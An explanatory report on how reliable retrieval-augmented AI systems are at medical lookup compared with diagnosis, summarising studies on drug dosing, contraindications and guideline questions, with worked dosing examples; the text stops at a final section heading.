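# Medical fact lookup and open-ended diagnosis: how reliable retrieval-augmented AI is at each

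## What separates looking up a medical fact from making a diagnosis?

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions put in ordinary language. On its own, it answers from what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program first finds passages in a collection of documents, and the model writes its answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, with Wikipedia as the collection. They wanted a system whose knowledge people could inspect, and could update by changing the documents. This is useful in medicine because guidelines change, new drugs arrive, and a doctor about to prescribe something may want to see the source for a dose.

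Several kinds of product now offer AI answers built on search. Reference tools for doctors draw on medical literature that a company has selected or licensed. One such tool, OpenEvidence, is free to verified health professionals in the United States and Canada and returns a summary with linked references. It has licensing deals with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network and Cochrane, among others (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026, *OpenEvidence*). General chatbots such as ChatGPT can search the open web, and anyone can use them. Search engines such as Google also place an AI-written summary above their ordinary results, so a person may get one without choosing to consult an AI.

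These products accept drug questions and descriptions of symptoms in the same text box. Doctors asked both kinds of question long before AI. Ely, Osheroff and colleagues (1999), in *Analysis of questions asked by family doctors regarding patient care*, followed family doctors in Iowa and sorted their questions into generic types. "What is the cause of symptom X?" and "What is the dose of drug X?" were among the three most common, but the doctors routinely looked up only the doses. A doctor can find a dose in a prescribing handbook in a minute or so, but no handbook states what is causing a particular patient's symptoms.

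### From a document collection to a written answer

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, called chunks, because a whole textbook is too long to give to a model and too broad to match against one question. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 100-word passages. In *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026) kept each passage within one section of a medical textbook and never ended it mid-sentence. Other designers let neighbouring passages overlap so that a fact near a cut is more likely to appear whole in one of them. *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support* describes 1,000-character passages that each share 150 characters with the next.

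Carelessly splitting a source text into passages does damage that no later step can repair. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions* gives an example from an anaesthesia textbook in which fixed-size splitting produced clipped phrases and stray page headers. If a dose table lands in one passage and its heading, "children under 12", in another, the doses look as though they apply to everybody, and this error is harder to spot.

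Next, an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The model is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Angiographic Prediction of Coronary Physiology*, for instance, each 500-character passage becomes a vector of 1,536 numbers. The same model, or one trained alongside it, also converts the user's question into a vector.

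Representing a text as a vector, a fixed number of values, loses detail. Two passages that differ only in a "not", or in 5 mg against 50 mg, can end up with nearly the same vector. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the vector's length also mathematically limits which sets of passages a search can return together, so some combinations will not be the top results for any question. This poses little risk when a question needs only one passage, but more when the answer depends on several particular passages at once.

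The software then ranks the passages by their similarity to the question. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

Here *q* is the question's vector, *p* is the passage's, and the sums cover every number in the vectors. The score ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. If vectors had only two numbers and the question's was (3, 4), a passage at (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and a passage at (4, −3) would score 0. Sultana and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 beforehand, so the bottom of the fraction equals 1 and the computer only has to multiply and add.

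A passage can score highly because it resembles the query, even if it doesn't answer it. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) describe a query about whether poison ivy is contagious that retrieved passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character.

The system then passes the *k* highest-scoring passages to the language model. Designers choose *k*, which was 6 for Sultana and colleagues and 16 for Kim and colleagues. Too small a *k* may leave out the passage that matters, while too large a *k* surrounds the useful text with irrelevant material. A plain ranking has no minimum score, so the system delivers *k* passages even if none of them contains the answer. In the simplest arrangement, which Kim and colleagues call conventional RAG, the system searches once, using the user's own question, and passes the top-ranked passages to the model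 unfiltered. More elaborate systems rewrite the question first or screen the passages afterwards.

In the last step, the model receives the question and the passages as a single text, usually with an instruction to cite sources, and writes an answer. It draws on its training as well as the passages, and a reader often cannot tell which of the two a sentence came from. Citations are meant to help with this, but the model writes those too. It can overlook the one useful passage, cite an irrelevant one, or produce a reference that matches nothing in the search results. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study of how the body handles the drug. The researchers in that study had used 400 mg but had not examined whether that dose was safe.

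### What makes something a lookup question

The answer to a lookup question is already written in a document. A clear example is "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) for a healthy adult?" Drug labels contain the figure, so the system only has to find it and copy it correctly. The question shares the label's vocabulary, which gives the ranking step a good chance of placing the label near the top. One search can be enough, because "healthy adult" covers everything the label's standard figure depends on. If the model gets the number wrong, a reader can open the cited label and catch the mistake.

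"What is causing my chest pain?" cannot be answered by lookup alone. In *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, Willis (2026) works through the case of a 55-year-old man who developed chest discomfort while gardening. No document contains the cause of this man's pain. Textbooks list possible causes of chest pain, so "What can cause chest pain?" is a lookup question, but its answer does not depend on what happened to him.

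The patient's wording is a poor guide to the right text because he would describe a sensation and an afternoon in the garden, while much of the literature is organized by disease name. His question also leaves out that the pain stops when he rests and that he has type 2 diabetes, and he may not know that either matters. *RGAR* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factual knowledge, the details in a patient's record, from conceptual knowledge, the general medicine in a document collection. Enlarging the collection adds conceptual knowledge but not the personal details missing from his question.

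Checking a diagnosis is harder too. Suppose the system replies that the man has angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart muscle) and links to a sound guideline on angina. He could have something else even if every sentence taken from the guideline is true. The link lets a reader check what the system wrote about angina, but somebody has to question the man, examine him and probably run tests to find out whether he has it.

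### How a clinician builds a differential diagnosis

A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, including dangerous ones to rule out. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes the diagnostic process as a cycle in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, and form a working diagnosis, which may be a list or a single condition. They repeat the cycle until they have reduced uncertainty enough to make a good decision about what to do next.

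In Willis's chest-pain case, the doctor first lists possible causes: a strained muscle, acid reflux, angina, anxiety and, less commonly, a spasm of the gullet or a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs). The doctor then considers the base rate, which is how common each condition is among people like the patient before taking the findings into account. Next, the doctor asks about the pain. If it comes on with exertion and goes away with rest, muscle strain and reflux become much less likely and angina more likely. The patient's diabetes and family history of heart disease also make angina more likely, but to a lesser degree. A normal examination and a normal heart tracing at rest change little, because both are compatible with angina. A raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, makes a probable heart problem overwhelmingly likely.

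Willis puts numbers on this kind of revision. The candidates become a set of probabilities *p* that add up to 1, and the doctor's remaining uncertainty is their entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Four equally likely diagnoses give an entropy of 2 bits. If a new finding changes their probabilities to 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits, so the finding removed 0.64 bits of uncertainty. A doctor can use the same measure to choose the next question or test, preferring the one likely to remove the most uncertainty. Few doctors do this calculation, and according to *Transforming clinical reasoning*, they typically follow the same loop of hypothesis, test and refinement using rules of thumb or learned patterns. Willis concedes that the true probabilities are often not known precisely.

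A condition may belong on the list of possible diagnoses because it is dangerous, even if it is unlikely. The National Academies name pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, among the diagnoses where delay can do serious harm. Doctors therefore test for them on much weaker suspicion than they would for less urgent conditions. A list of only the three most likely conditions could leave out one that proves fatal.

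A doctor can add to the list of possible diagnoses as well as shorten it. Willis describes a four-year-old with a fever and what looks like a viral rash. On closer examination, the doctor finds that the skin is mottled and that blood returns slowly to the legs after they are pressed. A serious bacterial infection now looks more likely, and the doctor may add causes that nobody had considered. The child goes straight to hospital and receives antibiotics before anyone has established the cause.

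That decision is an example of triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where, from self-care to an ambulance. Triage overlaps with diagnosis, but an adviser can judge the urgency correctly without knowing the cause, or name the right illness and still be wrong to recommend waiting until Monday.

### Questions that fall between the two

Many clinical questions include a lookup but also require something more. *Patient-Care Questions that Physicians Are Unable to Answer* (Ely, Osheroff and colleagues, 2007) categorizes questions that doctors had pursued without success, and several of its categories fit this description. One is the "conditional" question, "What is the management of X, given Y?", where the "given Y" makes the question hard to answer.

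Choosing a dose for a patient with kidney disease requires both published information and facts about the patient. If the drug leaves the body through the kidneys, its label may well contain a table of reduced doses. To use the table, a system needs a recent measurement of the patient's kidney function, and perhaps the patient's weight and a list of other medicines. The table is in the collection the system searches, but the measurements are in the patient's record, if anyone has taken them. If the system retrieves the standard adult dose instead, its answer could harm the patient even though it is accurate and properly cited.

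Interpreting an abnormal laboratory result is partly lookup and partly diagnosis. Any reference work gives the normal range for potassium, but what a value outside that range means depends on the patient. The National Academies give the example of clinicians who mistook a false positive HIV screening test in a low-risk patient for proof of infection. Ely and colleagues call the general type an "undiagnosed finding". The person asking wants to know what to do about a result whose cause is still unknown, so they are partly asking for a differential diagnosis.

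Other questions ask for the treatment of a case that the user describes. If the user names the disease, this is close to lookup, because a guideline probably covers it. If the user writes instead that a 72-year-old woman has had worsening trouble swallowing solids and is losing weight, the system has to suspect cancer before it can find the right guideline, and a mistake at that point leads it to search for the wrong one. Much of the research on medical AI uses questions like this in the form of vignettes, which are written patient cases for testing doctors or AI systems. Liang and colleagues point out that the writers of exam vignettes have already filtered the information. Someone has taken the history, chosen the tests and dropped most of what was irrelevant, and a multiple-choice exam also lists the possible diagnoses. A good score on such questions is therefore much stronger evidence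 of skill at weighing possible diagnoses than of skill at generating them or choosing what to ask.

Whether a drug can cause a particular symptom is often documented, but deciding whether it caused that symptom in a given patient is a diagnosis.

### Measuring the passages and the answer

A wrong answer from a RAG system can come from a bad search or from bad writing, and a single accuracy figure does not separate the two. Kim and colleagues measure both the search and the writing against a list of "must-have" statements, the facts that an adequate answer has to include. For example, if a healthy adult asks "How much paracetamol can I take?", the list might have four entries: 500 mg to 1 g at a time, at least four hours between doses, no more than 4 g in 24 hours, and a warning that many cold remedies also contain the drug.

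Retrieval precision is the share of retrieved passages that contain information the answer needs. If the search returns five passages and two support at least one of the four facts, precision is 40%. The other three count as irrelevant even if they discuss paracetamol's chemistry or history.

Coverage is the share of the needed facts that appear in the retrieved passages. If the two useful passages give the single dose, the interval and the daily limit, but nothing about cold remedies, coverage is three out of four, or 75%. Fetching more passages can raise coverage and never lowers it, but it usually lowers precision by adding irrelevant passages.

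Factuality measures whether the answer itself is true. If an answer makes five factual statements and one wrongly allows doses two hours apart, it scores 80% when each statement is scored separately. Kim and colleagues also score whole responses, failing any that contain a false statement. This second score is stricter and arguably more relevant to someone about to take the tablets.

Completeness is whether the answer includes the essential facts. A reply that gave only the single dose and the interval would be true but only 50% complete, with the daily limit missing. Completeness can exceed coverage, because the model may supply the warning about cold remedies from its training even when the search missed it. The model may also leave out a fact that the search found.

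The four measures are better suited to judging an answer about a drug dose than a list of possible diagnoses. Experts can agree on what an answer about a paracetamol dose must contain, but two good doctors may list different possible causes for the same chest pain, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their must-have statements may not capture every clinically acceptable answer. Researchers therefore often score ranked lists of diagnoses more simply, by how often the correct condition comes first or appears among the first three or five. This method requires cases with an eventually established diagnosis, and it gives no credit for rightly including a dangerous alternative.

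## How reliable are retrieval systems on drugs and doses?

Drug questions should suit retrieval well, because manufacturers have to publish a medicine's dose, uses and warnings. To measure retrieval's effect, researchers must ask the same model the same questions with and without a drug reference. Few studies do this, and most of those use small or older models.

### The same model with and without a reference

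*DrugRAG* (Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 141 multiple-choice practice questions for the US pharmacist licensing exam. Without retrieval, scores ranged from 46% for two small models to 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The study then retested five of the models with retrieval, and all five improved.

| Model | Alone | With retrieval | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
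|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 67% | 21 | 39% |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B | 46% | 59% | 13 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 71% | 10 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72% | 79% | 7 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 84% | 9 | 36% |

The small models gained the most percentage points, but they had the most room to improve. The error rate of Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest of the five, fell by almost as large a proportion as that of Llama 3.1 8B.

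It is unknown whether retrieval helps the best models, because Kazemzadeh and colleagues did not test the six highest scorers with it. These included Claude Opus 4.5 (87%), o3 (89%) and GPT-5, which missed only about 11 questions. If retrieval had removed a quarter of GPT-5's errors, the difference would have been three questions, too few to distinguish from chance in a test of this size.

Some of the gain may come from knowledge already in the strong models used for retrieval, a possible circularity that Kazemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. For each question, o3 selected three to six key terms, and a specialized drug-information model called Medical Chat used them to return up to 200 words of evidence. On its own, Medical Chat scored 85% on the same exam, higher than any of the five models scored with its help. The researchers had considered open databases of drug labels, but judged that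 these lacked the clinical synthesis exam questions call for.

A system for questions about drugs that injure the liver allows a cleaner comparison. Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026), in *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, built it on LiverTox, a US government reference covering more than 1,300 drugs. Three liver specialists scored replies to 25 questions from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had written each one. GPT-4o averaged 3.64 for accuracy on its own and 4.58 when given passages from LiverTox, and its average completeness score rose from 3.50 to 4.26.

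Telling GPT-4o to use LiverTox without supplying the text did not help. Its accuracy was 3.24, and in one answer it gave the LiverTox rating for the epilepsy drug phenytoin as C. The actual rating is A, the category for well-known causes of liver injury.

The specialists found no fabricated statements in the answers written with retrieval, and several in those written without it. However, the test favoured retrieval. LiverTox was both the retrieval source and the specialists' answer key, and they counted any statement missing from it as a fabrication, even if another source might have supported it. The search was also easy because the software went straight to a drug's entry whenever a question named the drug.

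Neither study reports how many of the wrong answers could have hurt someone. *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* comes closer. Its raters scored how strongly they agreed that a set of medication instructions contained harmful or incorrect information. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.41 alone and 1.98 with retrieval (lower is better), but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.29). ChatGPT-4.0 scored 1.64 without retrieval. For this task, switching to a stronger model may have helped at least as much as adding retrieval to a weak one.

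Studies of finished products can't separate those two effects. In *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model*, Hou, Gubili and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answers cancer clinicians' questions about herbs and supplements from a database at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. They asked five standard questions about each of 26 database entries, chosen for their extensive clinical data. Reviewers rated the system correct in 24 of 26 cases, compared with 16 for the best of nine general models. They rated it complete in 22 cases, compared with 23 for the most complete general models. The gain in correctness is large, but it was measured against different, older models available in April 2025.

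### Reasons not to take a drug

A contraindication is a reason a patient must not take a drug, such as pregnancy or a second drug that reacts badly with it. Missing one can do more harm than misstating what the drug is for. In *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used a public Korean database of contraindications to write 300 test questions, 100 each on pregnancy, young children and pairs of drugs. Half the questions in each group were about a drug or pair that the database lists as contraindicated.

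GPT-4o mini alone scored between 50% and 52%, about the same as chance. With retrieval, it scored 94% on drug safety in pregnancy, 92% on drug safety for children and 79% on drug pairs. (The paper's abstract gives 87%, 94% and 89% instead, but the detailed counts support the figures here.) Dangerous errors were more concentrated in drug pairs than these scores suggest. The system wrongly classed 21 of the 50 dangerous pairs as safe, compared with 5 of the 50 drugs unsafe in pregnancy and 6 of the 50 unsafe for children.

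Part of the reason is that the database contains only warnings. When the search finds none, the model treats the combination as safe, whether the pair is harmless or the search missed the warning. Pairs are also harder to search for, because the system has to find the one entry that covers both drugs.

Another weakness is that general reference text omits a drug's contraindications more often than its uses. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, checked 574 drugs against a medical database and found that Wikipedia mentions 20% of a drug's recorded uses but 10% of its contraindications. Abstracts of medical research papers had a similar gap. Official US drug labels had almost none, mentioning 24% of uses and 23% of contraindications for the drugs that had a label. All the figures are low partly because the database often lists a narrower form of a disease than the text does. The "Contraindications"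 section of the labels included under 3% of the recorded contraindications. Most of those the labels mentioned appeared only among other warnings, so a system that indexes only the "Contraindications" section would miss them.

Rayeed and colleagues then asked three small models multiple-choice questions about contraindications, first with general text and then with a passage from the drug's label. On the 135 questions where the label named the condition, the label passage raised accuracy from 40.0% to 55.8%. On the 211 where it did not, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. The models used a stated warning about as well as a stated benefit. They struggled because the text they received often lacked the warning.

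Drug labels do not discuss off-label use, meaning prescriptions for purposes the regulator has not approved, so a doctor asking for an off-label dose needs a guideline or a research paper. Off-label use makes up 30% to 80% of medication use in some fields, according to *Position* (2026).

Chatbots can also give mostly accurate answers that leave out precautions. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Copilot and Gemini were mostly accurate about cancer drugs taken by mouth, but the median completeness of their answers was only 61% and 74%, respectively. Their answers were least complete on the question about precautions.

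### A child's paracetamol dose in three steps

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 12 kg. The system must first find the dose per kilogram, which a suitable reference gives as 15 mg. Retrieval is well suited to this kind of lookup, but the system still has to find the right passage. The US labels in *FDARxBench* (2026), a set of 17,223 test questions about 700 drug labels, average 46 passages each. A citation doesn't guarantee that the search succeeded. Kim and colleagues traced one answer about ibuprofen to an irrelevant study.

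The second step is to turn the rule into an amount the parent can measure. If the bottle contains 120 mg in every 5 ml:

$$15\ \text{mg/kg}\times 12\ \text{kg}=180\ \text{mg},\qquad \frac{180\ \text{mg}}{120\ \text{mg}}\times 5\ \text{ml}=7.5\ \text{ml}$$

The answer "7.5 ml" may not appear in any document, and the right volume depends on the strength of the suspension. With a stronger suspension of 250 mg per 5 ml, 7.5 ml would deliver 375 mg, more than twice the intended dose.

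The third step is to check the child. Liver disease may make the standard dose unsafe. A cold remedy given at breakfast may have contained paracetamol, and earlier doses count towards the daily maximum. If the reference allows four doses in 24 hours, the maximum for this child is 720 mg, or 30 ml. A search can return all of these rules, but somebody has to ask what the child has already taken today.

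Evidence on the second step depends heavily on the model. Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, set nine calculations of this kind for 101 children's nurses and three models. GPT-4o and a Claude model answered all nine correctly, the nurses averaged 93%, and the small Llama 3 8B got six right. Satheesh Kumar and Bharathi (2026), in *Accuracy and Teachability of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Solving Pharmaceutical Calculations*, gave 35 problems to five free chatbots, which they do not name, and overall scores ranged from 69% to 89%. By the counts in their tables, 11 of the 35 answers on children's doses were wrong, compared with 5 of 35 on percentage and ratio problems. (Their text gives different scores for children's doses.)

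The mistakes can be large. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg a day of an antibiotic for a 10 kg toddler and said that this equalled 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. The correct conversion is 1.3 to 1.7 mg per kilogram per hour. The daily total was also less than half of what the researchers considered right. The model had first set out sensible equations, which would have made its answer more convincing to a hurried reader.

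Both calculation tests were small, and neither used retrieval. Good models already scored nine out of nine in 2024, so a current frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models available) should get a calculation as short as the paracetamol one right. Passing the arithmetic to a calculator program would remove most of the remaining risk, provided the model enters the right weight and bottle strength.

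The third step has proved much harder. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, most of them from Reddit, and sorted them by whether the proposed dose was allowed, prohibited or impossible to judge from the question. All the questions concerned adults, so the results bear on the child only indirectly. Eight models scored between 44.8% and 62.2%, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 49.6%. The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the 114 prohibited doses. In one case, GPT-4o mini accepted 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day, because it had checked the 4,000 mg daily limit but not the 1,000 mg limit on a single dose.

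The researchers then gave every model a sheet with the correct dosing rules, imitating a nearly ideal search that always returns the right page. Accuracy rose for all eight models, by a median of 3.7 points. False approvals rose for three models and fell for three, with a median change of zero. Six of the eight also became worse at identifying questions that lacked necessary information. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, identified 69.0% of such questions without the sheet and 33.3% with it. A model may answer because it has an authoritative page, even when the missing facts are about the person asking.

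An instruction to check the strength, timing and previous doses reduced false approvals for all eight models, and GPT-5.4-mini stopped making them altogether. But that model's overall accuracy fell to 30.9%, because it so often replied that it could not tell. Combining the instruction with the sheet lowered false approvals for seven models and raised accuracy for seven. Kousar and colleagues also tested an ordinary program with the dosing rules written into it. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions as people had worded them, and it got about a third of those right.

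The same kind of check matters more for patients with failing kidneys. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) gave four chatbots the medication lists and kidney function of 100 older hospital patients and asked whether any dose needed adjusting. Across 1,600 answers from October 2024, quality tended to fall and the potential for harm rose as kidney function worsened. In patients with severely reduced function, the potential for harm averaged "mild" for all four chatbots, but there were only eight such patients.

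Hambrick and colleagues chose cases that are difficult even for specialists: an adult and two children with acute kidney injury who needed antibiotics. In 2025, six investigators put the cases to the free versions of six AI tools. On average, the tools agreed with the doses the researchers had chosen from the literature 63% of the time, ranging from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, the reference tool for doctors. Answers also changed when the same investigator repeated a question. ChatGPT's highest recommended daily dose was on average more than five times its lowest. Because published evidence on dosing such patients is sparse, much of this task was not lookup.

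Some developers now build in a separate patient check. The system in *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* retrieves guidelines and similar cases. It also uses the admission notes and seven measures of liver and kidney function, and applies rules written by clinicians.

### Drugs newer than the model

The case for retrieval is strongest for drugs that regulators approved after a model's training ended. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration approved zilurgisertib (brand name Atebrioz) in September 2026 for FOP, a rare disease in which soft tissue turns to bone. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) dates the announcement to 25 September. A model whose training ended that summer may have learned about the drug's clinical trials, but not its approved dose or final warnings, because the label did not exist yet. Better reasoning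 can't supply those details, but a search system can find them if it has a copy of the new label.

The same applies when a regulator adds a warning to an old drug. This may be the riskier case, because the model can fluently give an answer that used to be correct. A model's knowledge can be a year out of date. For example, the GPT-4o that Barbonus and colleagues used in October 2024 had a knowledge cutoff of October 2023.

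None of the studies above scored new drugs separately, so the argument rests on how training works rather than on a measured gain. It also assumes that someone keeps the collection current. Hou and colleagues list this as a limitation of their system, which cannot use evidence not yet in its database. Even a new label may contain little information on some questions. According to *PregMedNet*, fewer than 20% of drugs newly approved in the US over a decade had adequate human data on safety in pregnancy and breastfeeding.

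### What exam questions leave untested

The *DrugRAG* scores are based on licensing questions that list four or five possible answers, one of them correct. A model can succeed by recognizing the right dose in the list, but a parent or nurse needs it to give the dose without being shown options. Rayeed and colleagues therefore treat multiple-choice accuracy as an upper limit on what a model could recall without answer choices.

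The question writers also supply the relevant facts, as in diagnostic vignettes, so a model never has to ask for the patient's weight or other medicines. It doesn't have to interpret casual or muddled wording either, and Kazemzadeh and colleagues did not rephrase their questions to test this. Real users may give only a brand name, for example, and several models in that study repeatedly confused Tavist with Tavist ND, which contains a different antihistamine.

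Finally, all wrong answers on an exam count equally. An overcautious choice and a tenfold overdose each lose one mark, so Gemini 3 Pro's 84% with retrieval doesn't show how many of its errors would have harmed a patient.

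## How reliable are retrieval systems on clinical guidelines?

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations for managing a condition, usually written by a panel of experts who have reviewed the evidence. Like a drug label, it contains written answers, but they are longer and come with more conditions. The 300 UK guidelines collected for *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) average 9,611 words.

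Retrieval makes language models considerably better at answering questions about guidelines. The share of answers that are still wrong ranges from almost none to about three or four in ten across studies, and depends largely on whether the search finds the right passage.

### Adding the guideline to the same model

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 50 questions about the German guideline on oral cavity cancer. Most questions asked for a fact or the strength of a recommendation, and 11 posed a clinical decision or a patient case. Each system answered every question three times, and three specialists rated the 900 answers from 1 to 5. A version of GPT-5 with the guideline uploaded averaged 3.80 for accuracy. GPT-5 with a tool for searching research papers averaged 3.50, and four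 other models with neither the guideline nor the search tool averaged between 2.54 and 2.86.

Those scores reflect both the effect of the guideline and differences between the models, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They asked five models the same questions with and without the five best-matching passages. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the answers without labels showing which came from models given the passages. It also flagged hallucinations, meaning claims that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or contained invented details.

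| Model | Accuracy alone (1–5) | Accuracy with guideline | Hallucinations alone | Hallucinations with guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | 28% | 4% |

When the five models had the guideline text, the share of their answers with a hallucination fell from 42% to 4%. The accuracy gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were small enough to be due to chance. But on 25 further questions about the same guideline, all five models clearly improved, and GPT-5's score rose from 4.08 to 4.72, so strong models can still benefit from having the text.

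The specialists could tell which answers had used the guideline, which weakens the grading. They guessed correctly 98.5% of the time, even though the researchers had deleted citations to prevent this. The specialists also gave the GPT-5 system with the uploaded guideline 4.78 in this round, compared with 3.80 in the first. Claude's scores closely matched theirs, so Claude may have shared any bias towards answers that sounded like the guideline.

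Some of the evidence does not depend on anyone's judgement of the answers. The search returned the right section among its top five passages 92% of the time. Retrieval also shortened the average answer from 484 words to 264, so Claude was not simply rewarding length when grading. Biased grading could have inflated the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold fall in hallucinations.

Better search would probably help further. When the researchers gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, it scored 4.96 and had no hallucinations.

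### How many answers are still wrong

In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) had two specialists grade answers to 85 questions about two German guidelines, one on acute stroke and the other on narrowing of the carotid arteries in the neck. The specialists classified each answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong, which shows more about how many answers a doctor could safely use than an average rating would. "Wrong" included critical omissions and dangerous advice as well as factual errors.

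GPT-4o mini alone got 20.0% of the questions right and 32.9% wrong, and the rest of its answers were inaccurate. With retrieval, it got 57.6% right and 15.3% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the four models tested with retrieval, with 70.6% right and 10.6% wrong. Llama 3.1 405B got 64.7% right and Mixtral 8x22B about 57%, but the differences among the four could be due to chance. These are 2024 models, but one wrong answer in ten is far too many for a tool that doctors might use without checking its answers.

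One of the researchers examined the 50 wrong answers that the four models gave with retrieval. In 40 cases, the search failed to supply suitable text. For example, it confused passages about surgery to clear the carotid artery with passages about stents, the tubes that hold an artery open. In eight cases, the model misread adequate text or went beyond it, and the other two errors came from poorly worded questions.

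The system that Lewis and colleagues built on guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) did much better. Seven clinicians rated its answers to 70 questions. When GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, the clinicians judged an average of about 68 complete, two partial and none wrong. They still considered an average of one answer unsafe, compared with three when o4-mini wrote the answers.

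In similar tests, both teams had a language model write a question from a passage, then checked whether the search returned that passage among its top five results. The German system's embedding model succeeded 74.7% of the time and the best NICE search 98.2%, even though the NICE search covered 10,195 passages and the German one only 770.

Part of the difference comes from how the systems were designed. The NICE team split structured files at their headings and used a second model to reorder the top results. The German team extracted text from PDFs and cut it into passages of up to 1,024 characters. Language may matter too. The German system's embedding model found the right passage in the English NICE guidelines 92.4% of the time, while keyword search did about equally well on both collections (82.0% in German and 80.6% in English). Vach and colleagues suggest that embedding models may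 struggle with specialized medical words.

The NICE results probably overstate how well the system would do in a clinic. A question written from a passage tends to share its vocabulary, which makes the search easier. Each of the 70 questions the clinicians assessed also required only one guideline.

The clinicians did not rate any model without retrieval, so the evidence for retrieval's effect comes from an automated "faithfulness" score, the share of an answer's claims that the guideline text supports. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% without retrieval and 99.3% with it. True claims from other sources also count as unsupported, so the lower score does not mean that 40% of the model's claims were false.

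The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4 a web search restricted to NICE's site. Its faithfulness was 88.3%, compared with 99.1% with the purpose-built system. Searching the right website was therefore useful, but less reliable than preparing the documents in advance.

### Comparison with junior doctors

Doctors make mistakes with guidelines too. In *Performance of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Models*, Tung, Le and colleagues (2025) compared a retrieval system with five junior doctors in Singapore. The system and the doctors had to decide whether and when to test 44 fictional patients for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that doctors measure in the blood to look for prostate cancer.

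The system's advice matched European or American guidelines in 95.5% of its answers. The doctors' answers matched 62.3% of the time from memory and 74.1% when they could consult any reference. The doctors both ordered unnecessary tests and missed tests that the guidelines recommended.

The doctors apparently made little use of the references. They averaged 28 seconds per case with them and 23 without, though the European guideline is 239 pages long. The result fairly represents how hurried non-specialists perform, but a specialist or a careful reader might have done much better.

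The study also cannot show how much retrieval contributed, because the researchers did not test the same model without the guidelines. Before the model used the guidelines, a separate calculator in the system estimated life expectancy from the patient's age and illnesses and ruled out screening for anyone unlikely to live another ten years.

The system gave the same result in all five runs of each case, so its ten wrong answers came from two patients. In one case, the calculator ruled out a 72-year-old who had strong risk factors for prostate cancer. In the other, the system recommended an unnecessary repeat test for a 55-year-old with a PSA of 2.8 ng/ml. The European passage it retrieved gave 3.0 as the usual threshold and advised repeating a "moderately elevated" result of up to 10, but the model treated 2.8 as moderately elevated.

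### The average gain across biomedical studies

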